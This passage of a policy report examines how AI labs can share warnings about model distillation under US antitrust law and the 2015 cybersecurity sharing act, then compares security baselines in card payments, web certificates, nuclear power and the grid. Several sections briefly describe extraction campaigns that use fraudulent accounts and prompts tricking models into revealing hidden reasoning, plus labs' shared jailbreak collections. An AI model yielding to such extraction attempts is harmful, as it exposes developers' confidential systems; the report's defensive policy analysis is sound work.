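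The electricity sector fits the same pattern. NERC both runs a sharing centre and enforces mandatory security standards, but it keeps the centre's information away from its enforcement staff. A utility that expected a fine for reporting a break-in would be slow to report it, so the centre works partly because it can't punish anyone. The pressure on careless utilities has to come from the standards.

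Labs face the same choice if they set up their own centre. A centre where labs can speak openly about accounts they failed to close would be badly placed to penalise them for those failures. And a lab that refuses strict checks because they drive customers away already knows about the danger, so another warning would not change how many customers the checks would lose it.

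## What AI labs may share with one another under antitrust law

Unlike towns that share cyber warnings, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers, so antitrust law applies to agreements among them. American law leaves them plenty of room to exchange technical warnings but much less to agree on how strictly to treat customers, although they may need that agreement more under the weakest-link rule.

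### What the labs share now

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deal that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Members voluntarily share information, only with one another, about flaws in models, threats (including likely attackers and indicators), and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before that, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and set up legal protections.

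The agreement is meant to manage risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, and the announcement does not mention distillation. Distillation can still count as a threat, because the Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning fits that definition well, but buying ordinary answers and training on them fits it poorly.

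In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It again left out distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that by April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect distillation attempts that violate their terms of service. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* adds that US authorities put the labs' lost revenue at billions of dollars a year. The labs have not said how many accounts they closed because of another lab's warning.

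*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members of the Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These include the three big cloud platforms, which see traffic that the labs may not. But CNAS pointed out that xAI was still not a member in June 2026, and the American agencies' September advisory named xAI's models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot used. A warning shared only with members would therefore not reach xAI, even though its models are a known source. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. CNAS would also admit aggregators such as OpenRouter, solely to stop distillation.

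The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a separate centre, an AI-ISAC. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that the Department of Homeland Security set one up so that AI developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence. They are mainly concerned with attackers who tamper with models, for example by planting hidden behaviour in the training data. In June 2026 CNAS was still describing the AI-ISAC as a proposal.

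CNAS would have the centre handle broad exchange between government and industry, and a company-run forum handle fast exchange about distillers. Companies could also require reciprocity more easily in a private forum. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as published on govinfo, bars federal bodies from requiring a company to supply threat indicators in order to receive them, which would limit a government-run centre's ability to stop free riding.

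CNAS's proposed forum would work like the shared database that internet companies use against terrorist material. Each lab would upload hashes of suspicious prompts, and a match between two labs would reveal a campaign without either lab seeing the other's text. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, and distillers send many variations of the same request. The labs would need hashes that stay similar when the prompts are similar, and those reveal more about what customers wrote.

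### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal whatever reasons the companies give. Competitors may not fix prices, limit output together, rig bids or divide customers among themselves. These agreements are illegal per se, so a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. The government can also bring criminal charges, with up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines for companies that can reach $100 million or more.

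Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which has three steps. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them offer a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

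Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win receive three times their loss. Each company in an illegal agreement is liable for the whole amount and cannot make the others contribute. A small lab could therefore end up paying for harm caused mostly by large ones, which gives it a reason to avoid joint schemes that the large labs consider safe.

The offence requires an agreement, so the legal risk begins when labs promise each other to act. If Anthropic introduces identity checks and OpenAI decides on its own to do the same, neither has broken the law, even if OpenAI was waiting to see what Anthropic would do. Labs can therefore use Varian's remedy for the weakest-link game, in which a leader acts visibly and the others follow, without ever speaking to each other.

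### Why prices, capacity and customer lists are sensitive

An exchange of information can be illegal even if the companies agree on nothing else. A lab that is considering a price increase would normally worry about losing customers to a competitor. If it learns that the competitor plans the same increase, or has no spare chips to serve new customers, it can raise its price without that worry. Sharing customer lists allows a less visible arrangement, in which each lab leaves the other's clients alone.

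In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. The Supreme Court found this illegal, even though the companies had not promised to stick to those prices.

*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) reached the opposite result, and its facts resemble extraction. Builders could reserve cement for a specific job at a guaranteed price. When the market price rose, some of them claimed the full amount for the same job from several manufacturers and used the surplus elsewhere. No manufacturer could spot this from its own records, so the manufacturers pooled theirs. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors may exchange information to protect themselves from fraud. The manufacturers had also circulated the names of late-paying customers, which the Court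 accepted because each manufacturer remained free to decide how to treat those customers.

Labs that pool records to find a distiller with accounts at several of them are doing much the same thing. They have to take more care with these records, because the number of requests from a large account also shows how much business a competitor does. A forum could reduce this risk by sharing only that an account's pattern matched, without its volume or what it paid.

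### What the antitrust agencies have said

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". According to CNAS, they reasoned that this information is technical and limited, and does not include competitively sensitive matters such as prices. CNAS wants the agencies to issue similar guidance on sharing signs of distillation.

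The agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) covered joint projects more generally. The agencies acknowledged that customers can benefit when competitors work together, and explained how they would weigh the benefits against the harm. They also said they would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market.

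In December 2024 the agencies withdrew these guidelines without issuing a replacement, and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions. The safe zone would not have covered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together, because their combined share would have been far above 20 per cent of almost any market for leading AI models. But the labs did lose the agencies' account of how they would analyse a large collaboration, along with worked examples that lawyers could compare with a proposed collaboration.

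Labs can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The 2014 statement grew out of such a request, which an electricity industry research body made in 2000. The department's answer is useful, but it does not bind the courts or prevent customers from suing.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies much stronger protection than agency guidance does, because its antitrust exemption binds private plaintiffs as well as the agencies. Under the official text on govinfo, companies do not violate any antitrust law when they exchange a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help one another prevent, investigate or limit a threat.

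The Act still does not permit price fixing, division of markets, boycotts or attempts to monopolise. Nor does it permit companies to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A centre may send out suspicious addresses, but it cannot use its security work as cover for agreements that antitrust law has always banned.

Whether the exemption covers extraction depends on the definition of a cybersecurity threat. A threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. The U.S. Code (2024) makes an exclusion for conduct that "solely" breaks the terms of service or the licence that a company sets for a "consumer". Without this exclusion, a company could treat a customer who shared a password as a cyber threat.

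The words "solely" and "consumer" both matter for extraction. The operators of the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI broke the company's terms, but they also tried to obtain reasoning that OpenAI keeps confidential. That is an attack on the confidentiality of information in a system, so the labs could probably share indicators from the campaign with full protection.

The larger campaigns against Claude are harder to classify. Fraudulent accounts, false locations and resold credentials go beyond a breach of terms, and a court might treat them as ways of defeating a security control, which the Act covers. But the answers were not confidential, since Claude gave them to whoever asked. A defendant could argue that nobody harmed Anthropic's systems and that Anthropic was really complaining about what happened to the answers afterwards.

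The protection is weakest when a business customer opens an account under its own name, pays for it and trains a competing model on the answers. The exclusion for consumer terms would not apply, because the customer's terms are commercial. But the customer's conduct must still meet the Act's definition of a threat, and breaking a contract through an honestly opened account probably doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum says adversarial distillation often involves a breach of a developer's terms, and a plaintiff could quote that statement to argue that the Act does not apply.

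How much privacy law restricts sharing also depends on whether the information is an indicator under the 2015 Act, which lets companies share indicators despite other laws. Other information comes under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS calls that law's effect on industry-wide sharing unsettled. The law is stricter about what customers write than about records such as account details and network addresses, which a provider may generally give to another company but not to a government body. Labs would therefore probably find it easier to tell each other where a request came from than to share the prompt, or perhaps even a code calculated from it. It is also unsettled whether the law covers AI services in the same way as email.

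The 2015 Act also doesn't override contracts, including Amazon's promise not to share customers' prompts with the companies whose models it hosts. Cloud platforms would have to change their terms before sharing those prompts, and some customers might object.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods in government funding bills, and it has lapsed a handful of times in two years, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March.

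The Act was in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. A lab that builds an automatic exchange with its competitors needs protection that lasts for years, because its lawyers would have to consider switching the exchange off each time the Act lapsed.

The lapses seem to have harmed existing arrangements less than expected. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, has not seen "too much change". He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Labs are in that position, since most of their sharing about distillation began after the Act first expired.

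### From a network address to a common price

The table sorts five things that labs might do together. The ratings assume that the labs involved have a large share of the market.

| What the labs do | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a network address that a distiller used | Likely safe | It is technical and tells a competitor nothing about prices or plans |
| Name a customer they suspect | Uncertain | Warnings about fraud are lawful, but customer lists are sensitive and the suspicion may be wrong |
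| Agree to ban a customer | Risky | A court may treat it as a boycott |
| Agree to hide their models' reasoning | Uncertain | It may be a security standard or an agreement to offer a worse product |
| Agree on a price | Risky | It is illegal whatever the reason |

The cement case supports naming a suspect as long as each lab then makes its own decision. Naming a suspect is safer when the report concerns fraud, such as a false identity or a stolen payment card, and includes the evidence. Accusing a real company without evidence is riskier, because the company could lose several suppliers at once and sue the lab that named it. If the conduct falls outside the 2015 Act, the Act would not protect that lab.

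A joint ban is legally different because the labs would no longer be deciding separately. In the 1930s, American dress designers were losing sales to cheap copies, and the members of the Fashion Originators' Guild agreed not to supply shops that sold them. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in 1941. It added that even if copying had been illegal in every state, the designers could not lawfully have joined together to suppress it.

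Labs could distinguish their case from the Guild's because a distiller that uses false accounts has deceived the lab directly, whereas the Guild punished shops for dealing with copiers. That distinction is weaker if labs jointly refuse to supply an aggregator because it also sells access to distilled models. Like the shops, an aggregator is an independent seller, and cutting it off would reduce customers' access to cheaper competitors.

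Suppose a lab sends out a warning and three others close the same customer's accounts within a day. This is lawful if each of the three checked its own records first. A plaintiff would still cite the timing as evidence of a secret agreement, so each lab would be wise to record its reasons for closing the accounts. Checking and documenting take time, which helps a distiller that can replace its accounts within hours.

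An agreement among labs to hide their models' reasoning is harder to judge, because customers value the reasoning and the agreement would end any competition to show more of it. Courts accept many technical standards under the rule of reason, especially when the standard is open to all and companies remain free to depart from it. But arguing that an agreement makes the public safer is a weak defence by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

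Shared limits on how much each customer can use raise a similar problem, because an agreement among competitors to sell less to each customer is close to an agreement to limit output. Labs could more safely share research on which patterns of use are suspicious and then each set their own limits.

The three largest American labs are also planning a body that could write common rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But the government supervises FINRA, and that supervision is an important reason courts have shielded some securities-market rules from antitrust law. An unsupervised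 body of three competitors could not claim protection on that ground.

Membership rules can also create antitrust risk. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its members could keep their local competitors out. Under the 2015 Act, sharing indicators with one company does not entitle another to receive them. But if the Forum's warnings became essential to running an AI service, a lab that the others had refused to admit might have an antitrust case. Admitting any lab willing to report its own incidents would be easier to defend and would also discourage free riding.

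### The case for an exemption

Felstead argues that when the law is unclear, legal advice about a possible antitrust case may lead a lab to avoid a project even if it would be legal. Competition may then push all of the labs to neglect safety. Felstead proposes that Congress or the agencies offer clearer rules and safe harbours, modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation in a 2024 submission to a federal agency. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) again called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing.

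Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss safety with one another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

In the lawsuit, filed on 18 September, chatbot subscribers argue that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit does not concern extraction, and the plaintiffs face a considerable obstacle, since similar public statements do not prove that the companies promised each other anything. But the case shows that agency guidance would not eliminate the risk, because subscribers can sue whatever the Justice Department thinks, and defending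 a case is expensive even for a company that wins.

In the earlier example of two labs, sharing information raised each lab's payoff by 0.76, but a small risk of liability might still deter them. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 0.3 per cent chance that a court will find it liable for customers' losses of 100. With triple damages, the expected cost is 0.9, so the lab refuses to share. If it had to pay only the actual losses, the expected cost would be 0.3 and sharing would be worthwhile.

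Congress has already limited antitrust damages for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research project face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, and courts must judge the project by the rule of reason. Labs that develop classifiers together could probably use the Act, but exchanging live warnings about customers is less clearly research.

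### The case against an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their view carries some weight because the Chamber represents businesses, which often complain about too much antitrust enforcement. However, many of its members also buy AI services and would pay any higher prices that resulted from an exemption.

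An antitrust exemption might not bring many labs into cooperation by itself. The Forum says its members have already exchanged sensitive material while complying with antitrust law, and OpenAI shared what it learned from the July campaign. These exchanges suggest that legal risk has slowed cooperation without preventing it, as CNAS also argues. Legal protection also did little to attract companies to the government's free indicator programme.

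A broad exemption could also harm customers. Part of the revenue that labs lose to distillation is money that customers save by using cheaper models. Those savings do not excuse fraud, but labs that act together against distillers are also acting together against low-priced competitors, and they may not separate the two motives carefully. Felstead's case for cooperation rests on catastrophic risks to the public, so it supports sharing information about a method for extracting help with biological weapons more strongly than it supports protecting a lead in office software.

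The arguments for and against letting labs coordinate are most evenly matched for strict checks that drive customers away. An agreement among labs to adopt such checks would help because it would leave those customers fewer places to go. A court would suspect it for the same reason, since antitrust law exists largely to preserve customers' ability to leave.

Antitrust law also interferes with the remedy in Barbieri and Malueg's model, in which players tell each other exactly what effort costs them. Each lab would have to reveal how many customers it expects to lose through stricter checks, and Congress left exchanges of cost information out of the 2015 exemption. A neutral body could collect the figures and publish an average, but with three labs, each could remove its own figure from the average and make a good guess at the others.

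An exemption for technical warnings seems much easier to justify than one for rules that labs adopt jointly, because warnings contain little commercial information and the existing Act already covers most of them. Adding extraction to the Act's definitions would protect labs against private suits, which guidance cannot do, and would keep the bans on boycotts and on exchanging costs and customer lists.

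### Bills before Congress

Daniel favours this kind of change. He believes the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from including distillation attacks. He would first renew the Act unchanged for a few years, to give Congress time to work on new definitions.

Three bills would extend the Act until 2035, and Roll Call does not describe any of them as adding distillation to what the Act covers. Senator Gary Peters sponsors two of them. One leaves the Act unchanged, and the other would also protect companies that shared information while the Act had lapsed. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved the third, by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, which makes selected changes to the Act. DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*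 (2026) that banks, utilities and other industries urged Congress in November to put a renewal into the annual defence bill.

Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal. He wants to add a rule against government pressure on social media companies to remove posts, a change that has little to do with sharing indicators. The obstacle may disappear in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects the committee to be led by Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsors the ten-year renewal without changes.

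The main bill on extraction itself is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April 2026. According to CNAS, it declares extraction by "entities of concern" a threat to national security and directs the government to identify and punish those responsible. It is therefore aimed at distillers' incentives and would not settle what labs may tell each other. If it deterred distillers, labs would need less defence, and their failure to coordinate would do less harm. But the government cannot punish a distiller without identifying the company behind thousands of false accounts, and the evidence may be spread over several labs.

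Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The labs may lobby together for the next versions without antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even by companies that want a law to limit competition. They can jointly ask Congress for a common rule on customer checks that they could not safely agree on among themselves.

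## Arrangements that raised security baselines in other industries

Even if labs cannot safely agree among themselves on strict customer checks, they could all meet a standard that someone else imposes. Several industries acquired a minimum level of security for every member this way. In most of them, a gatekeeper enforced the standard by threatening to withhold something members needed, such as card payments or insurance. Information-sharing centres lack that power.

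### A security standard for card payments

A shop that stores card numbers carelessly puts other people's money at risk, because thieves can use the numbers elsewhere. In 2006 Mastercard, American Express and other card companies set up a council to write a single data security standard, PCI DSS, for every business that handles card payments. The council leaves fines to the card companies, each of which sets its own (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). No government regulates the standard, but a business that breaks it can lose the ability to take cards, according to *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, a guide from the law firm Manatt.

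Every shop that takes cards needs a bank to process the payments, and the card companies rely on that bank to vet the shop and then monitor its compliance. The card companies do not publish their fines, but *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry reports of $5,000 to $100,000 a month. A company as big as Meta would pay less than a thousandth of one per cent of its revenue even at the top rate, while a shop with sales of $10 million a year would pay 0.6 per cent at the bottom rate. The fines therefore take the smallest share of revenue from the companies that can lose the most card numbers at once.

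Full compliance fell from 43.4 per cent of organisations in 2020 to 32.4 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023. Park and Hastings treat the 2023 figure as temporary, because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. A company that misses one requirement does not count as fully compliant, so the figures overstate the neglect, but most members still do not meet the baseline.

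Park and Hastings blame the banks' conflict of interest. A bank earns money from the shops it supervises, and a strict bank may lose them to a lenient one, much as a strict lab may lose customers. They recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of violations, but are wary of much larger fines, which might lead shops to stop taking cards.

Park and Hastings' statistical case is weaker than this diagnosis. They compare PCI DSS with three sets of legal rules and report success rates of 32 per cent for the card standard, 70 per cent for the EU's network security directive, 87 per cent for the EU's data protection regulation and 92 per cent for HIPAA, the American law on health data. But the 70 per cent figure is the projected share of EU countries that would have written the directive into national law, and the two highest figures come from counting fines. For HIPAA, they divided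 22 penalties by 2.5 to 3 million organisations, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted it from one. A regulator that never fined anyone would score 100 per cent on this measure. Multiplying by 100,000 instead would have given HIPAA a score between 12 and 27 per cent. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence on whether tougher penalties raise compliance.

### Chip cards and the shift of liability

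The card networks had more success with a rule that made whichever party was slower to adopt chip cards, the bank or the shop, pay for the resulting fraud. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in shops. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for every payment, but it works only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. American shops had little reason to buy terminals while the banks bore the losses.

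In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that, from October 2015, a shop that could not read a card's chip would bear the loss from fraud. If the bank and the shop had both adopted chips, or neither had, the bank would still bear the loss.

An example with invented numbers shows why the rule change gave both banks and shops a reason to invest. Suppose a bank expects to lose 10 to counterfeit cards at one shop, chip cards cost the bank 3, and a terminal costs the shop 4. Under the old rule the bank bears the fraud losses, so the shop does not buy the terminal, and chip cards would not stop the fraud there. Under the new rule the bank saves 10 by issuing chip cards, because either the shop buys a terminal and the fraud stops, or the shop bears the loss. The shop then buys the terminal to avoid losing 10. Unlike the airlines in the baggage example, the bank can invest first without relying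 on others to do the same. The shop is also like a lab under Varian's negligence rule, since meeting the standard ends its liability.

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, reports that payments in which both the card and the terminal used a chip rose from under 5 per cent of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022. Other countries had already moved to chips, so the United States would probably have followed eventually, but the timing makes it likely that the rule sped up adoption. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to comply, so comparing them with other shops before that date would test the rule's effect better than national totals can.

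It is much less clear that the rule reduced fraud. The table shows Hayashi's estimates of how many cents were lost to fraud for every $100 spent in person with ordinary debit cards.

| Type of fraud | Type of network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | Usually asks for a PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Counterfeit cards | Usually does not | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Lost or stolen cards | Usually asks for a PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 |
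| Lost or stolen cards | Usually does not | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Both types of network shifted liability, but counterfeit fraud ended lower on only one of them. Hayashi suggests that criminals may have bypassed the chip by stealing card data with a device hidden in a card reader, then making a copy with a deliberately broken chip so that the terminal fell back on the magnetic stripe. Similarly, a lax reseller can leave a lab's model exposed even if the lab defends its own service. In France and Australia, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was about 0.1 cents.

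American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports that chips greatly reduced counterfeit fraud in shops but pushed criminals towards online payments, which don't use the chip. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the shift. By 2021, merchants were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud on the networks that usually skip the PIN, while banks were losing 4.3 cents.

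### Browser makers and careless certificate issuers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. Browsers generally accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust. This is one of the closest real examples of the weakest-link rule, because an impostor needs to fool only the most careless authority, and choosing a careful one doesn't protect the bank.

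Browser makers set the security baseline for certificate authorities because they decide which ones their browsers trust. They can check compliance easily because anyone can search public Certificate Transparency logs for the certificates an authority has issued. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes such a check on Symantec, then a major authority. Symantec had admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domain owners, who included Google and Opera. Sleevi's team at Google found several more in the logs with a few minutes of work and sent the results to other companies that maintain lists of trusted authorities for independent checking.

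By March 2017, Google was accusing Symantec of wrongly issuing 30,000 certificates and proposing to withdraw trust from it in stages. According to The Hacker News (2017), Symantec called the claim "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out even though every major authority had made such mistakes. The second complaint deserves some weight. No court or regulator oversees a browser maker's choice of whom to punish, and Google was judging a competitor, having started its own certificate authority that January. The public logs and the open debate on a mailing list limited the danger of unfair treatment, because anyone could check the evidence.

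The parties settled on a plan at the end of July. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reduce and eventually remove its trust in Symantec's infrastructure, and independent partners would run a replacement while Symantec rebuilt its own. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead, as The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) reports.

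Google could impose a penalty this severe because websites could buy certificates from other authorities. But if Chrome had dropped Symantec immediately, visitors to thousands of websites that had done nothing wrong would have seen security warnings, so Google had to move more slowly. Almost two years passed between Sleevi's post and the final plan.

The threat that browsers would stop trusting its certificates very probably drove Symantec out of the business, because the order of events makes other explanations unlikely. It is harder to tell whether the episode made the remaining authorities more careful, because certificate logs changed what outsiders could see over the same period. Suppose authorities issue 100 bad certificates a year and outsiders find 20 of them. If the authorities then cut their errors to 50 while better logs let outsiders find 60 per cent, the number found rises to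 30, so the record looks worse even though the web is safer.

### Nuclear power and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other nuclear plants realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. INPO's standards often go beyond legal requirements, which a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), enforces separately.

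The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) gives the fullest account of how INPO checks compliance. It describes an inspection of each plant every two years by a team of about twenty. A third of the team works for INPO permanently, a third is on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. With preparation and review, an inspection takes five to six weeks.

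Each plant then receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names only the plants with the best grade. No one outside the industry learns the other grades except the insurer and, when problems are serious, the NRC.

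The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges less to plants with top INPO grades. It also requires every customer to belong to INPO or prove that it has equally good oversight. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) noted that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance.

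INPO's early test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep at work. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and kept up the pressure, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and by 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs. The episode established INPO's reputation, but getting this result took more than three years and a regulator with legal powers.

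INPO also sends experts from better-run plants to weaker ones and leaves strong plants mostly to themselves, according to its section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). Its budget is about $110 million, or $5 million for each of its 22 members, and utilities expected to lend about 650 staff for short assignments in 2025.

The industry's record improved a great deal. INPO's figures compare the early 1980s with 2007.

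| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum possible output produced | 63 per cent | Above 91 per cent |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Radiation dose and workplace accident rates | – | One-seventh of the 1980s level |

In *Hostages of Each Other*, his book on the change, Rees credits self-regulation with surprising success. He may well be right, but the figures alone can't establish it, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. The government also reformed its own regulation after Three Mile Island, and utilities had commercial reasons to improve, since a plant that runs 91 per cent of the time earns far more than one that runs 63 per cent. Peach Bottom is better evidence, because INPO identified a specific problem there and pushed until the managers left.

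The regulator's ratings are now also favourable. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its best category for 2025. But progress has not been steady, and emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gives this criticism some support. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades, the industry learned of severe damage to the lid of the plant's reactor vessel. INPO later attributed the damage partly to a poor safety culture.

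### Mandatory cyber standards for the electricity grid

In August 2003, a blackout not caused by a cyberattack cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and discredited the industry's voluntary reliability rules. In 2005 Congress gave NERC, the body that already wrote those rules, the authority to develop binding ones, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, became mandatory in 2008.

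Regional bodies audit the utilities, and FERC has also run its own audits every year since the 2016 financial year (FERC, 2025). The largest publicised fine was $10 million, in 2019. NERC withheld the company's name, but E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* identified it as Duke Energy and reported that the fine was more than triple the previous record for security violations. SecurityWeek counted 127 violations, of which NERC classed 13 as serious. The fine was roughly 0.04 per cent of the company's annual revenue of about $24 billion.

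There is no good measure of how much safer the grid has become. Successful cyberattacks on it are too rare for their number to be informative, even if every utility reported them. FERC (2024) found that most security processes at the utilities it audited met the mandatory rules, but that possible violations and security risks remained. This describes compliance sixteen years after the rules took effect, and FERC gives no figure from before them for comparison.

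The best evidence comes from *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 22 professionals who had implemented, audited, drafted or advised on the standards. All agreed that the rules give the sector a basic level of security. They may be inclined to value the rules because they have built careers on them, but they also criticised them at length.

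Fourteen interviewees complained that a utility must meet every requirement without a single lapse. A utility that correctly performs 99.9 per cent of 10,000 required checks in a year still commits ten violations and has to document each one. Utilities must also identify and assess new security patches every 35 days. One interviewee called this probably the biggest waste of time in the standards, because many suppliers do not say which patches concern security.

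Rules also go out of date. The password rule requires at least eight characters of several kinds, which hinders the use of the longer, simpler passphrases that experts now recommend. The drafters responded by writing newer rules as goals and leaving the method to the utility. Large utilities like this freedom, but small ones have fewer staff to work out a method and want step-by-step instructions. Auditors and utilities then disagree about whether a method meets the goal.

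Interviewees quoted by Control Global described utilities that avoided the standards by replacing modern network cables with old-fashioned serial ones, because the standards didn't cover equipment on serial cables. Other utilities weighed the cost of compliance against the likely fine. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?* warns that people may come to see the standards as doing more harm than good. Compliance on paper is therefore a problem, but the interviews don't show how common it is, and even the critics mostly want to repair the standards.

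### What made the penalties credible

The table compares the arrangements, with chip cards separate from the card data standard.

| Arrangement | Gatekeeper | Who can see members' efforts | Penalty | Help for weak members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card data standard | Card companies, through shops' banks | Mainly the shop and its bank | Fines, or loss of card payments | Little beyond written guidance |
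| Chip cards | Card networks | The bank and network, from payment records | The cost of the fraud | None in the rule itself |
| Web certificates | Browser makers | Anyone, through public logs | Loss of browsers' trust | Time and partners to rebuild |
| Nuclear power | The insurer, backed by the NRC | Other chief executives and the insurer | Peer pressure, dearer or no insurance | Expert visits and staff on loan |
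| Electricity | NERC and FERC | Auditors, largely from documents | Fines | Detailed instructions in some rules |

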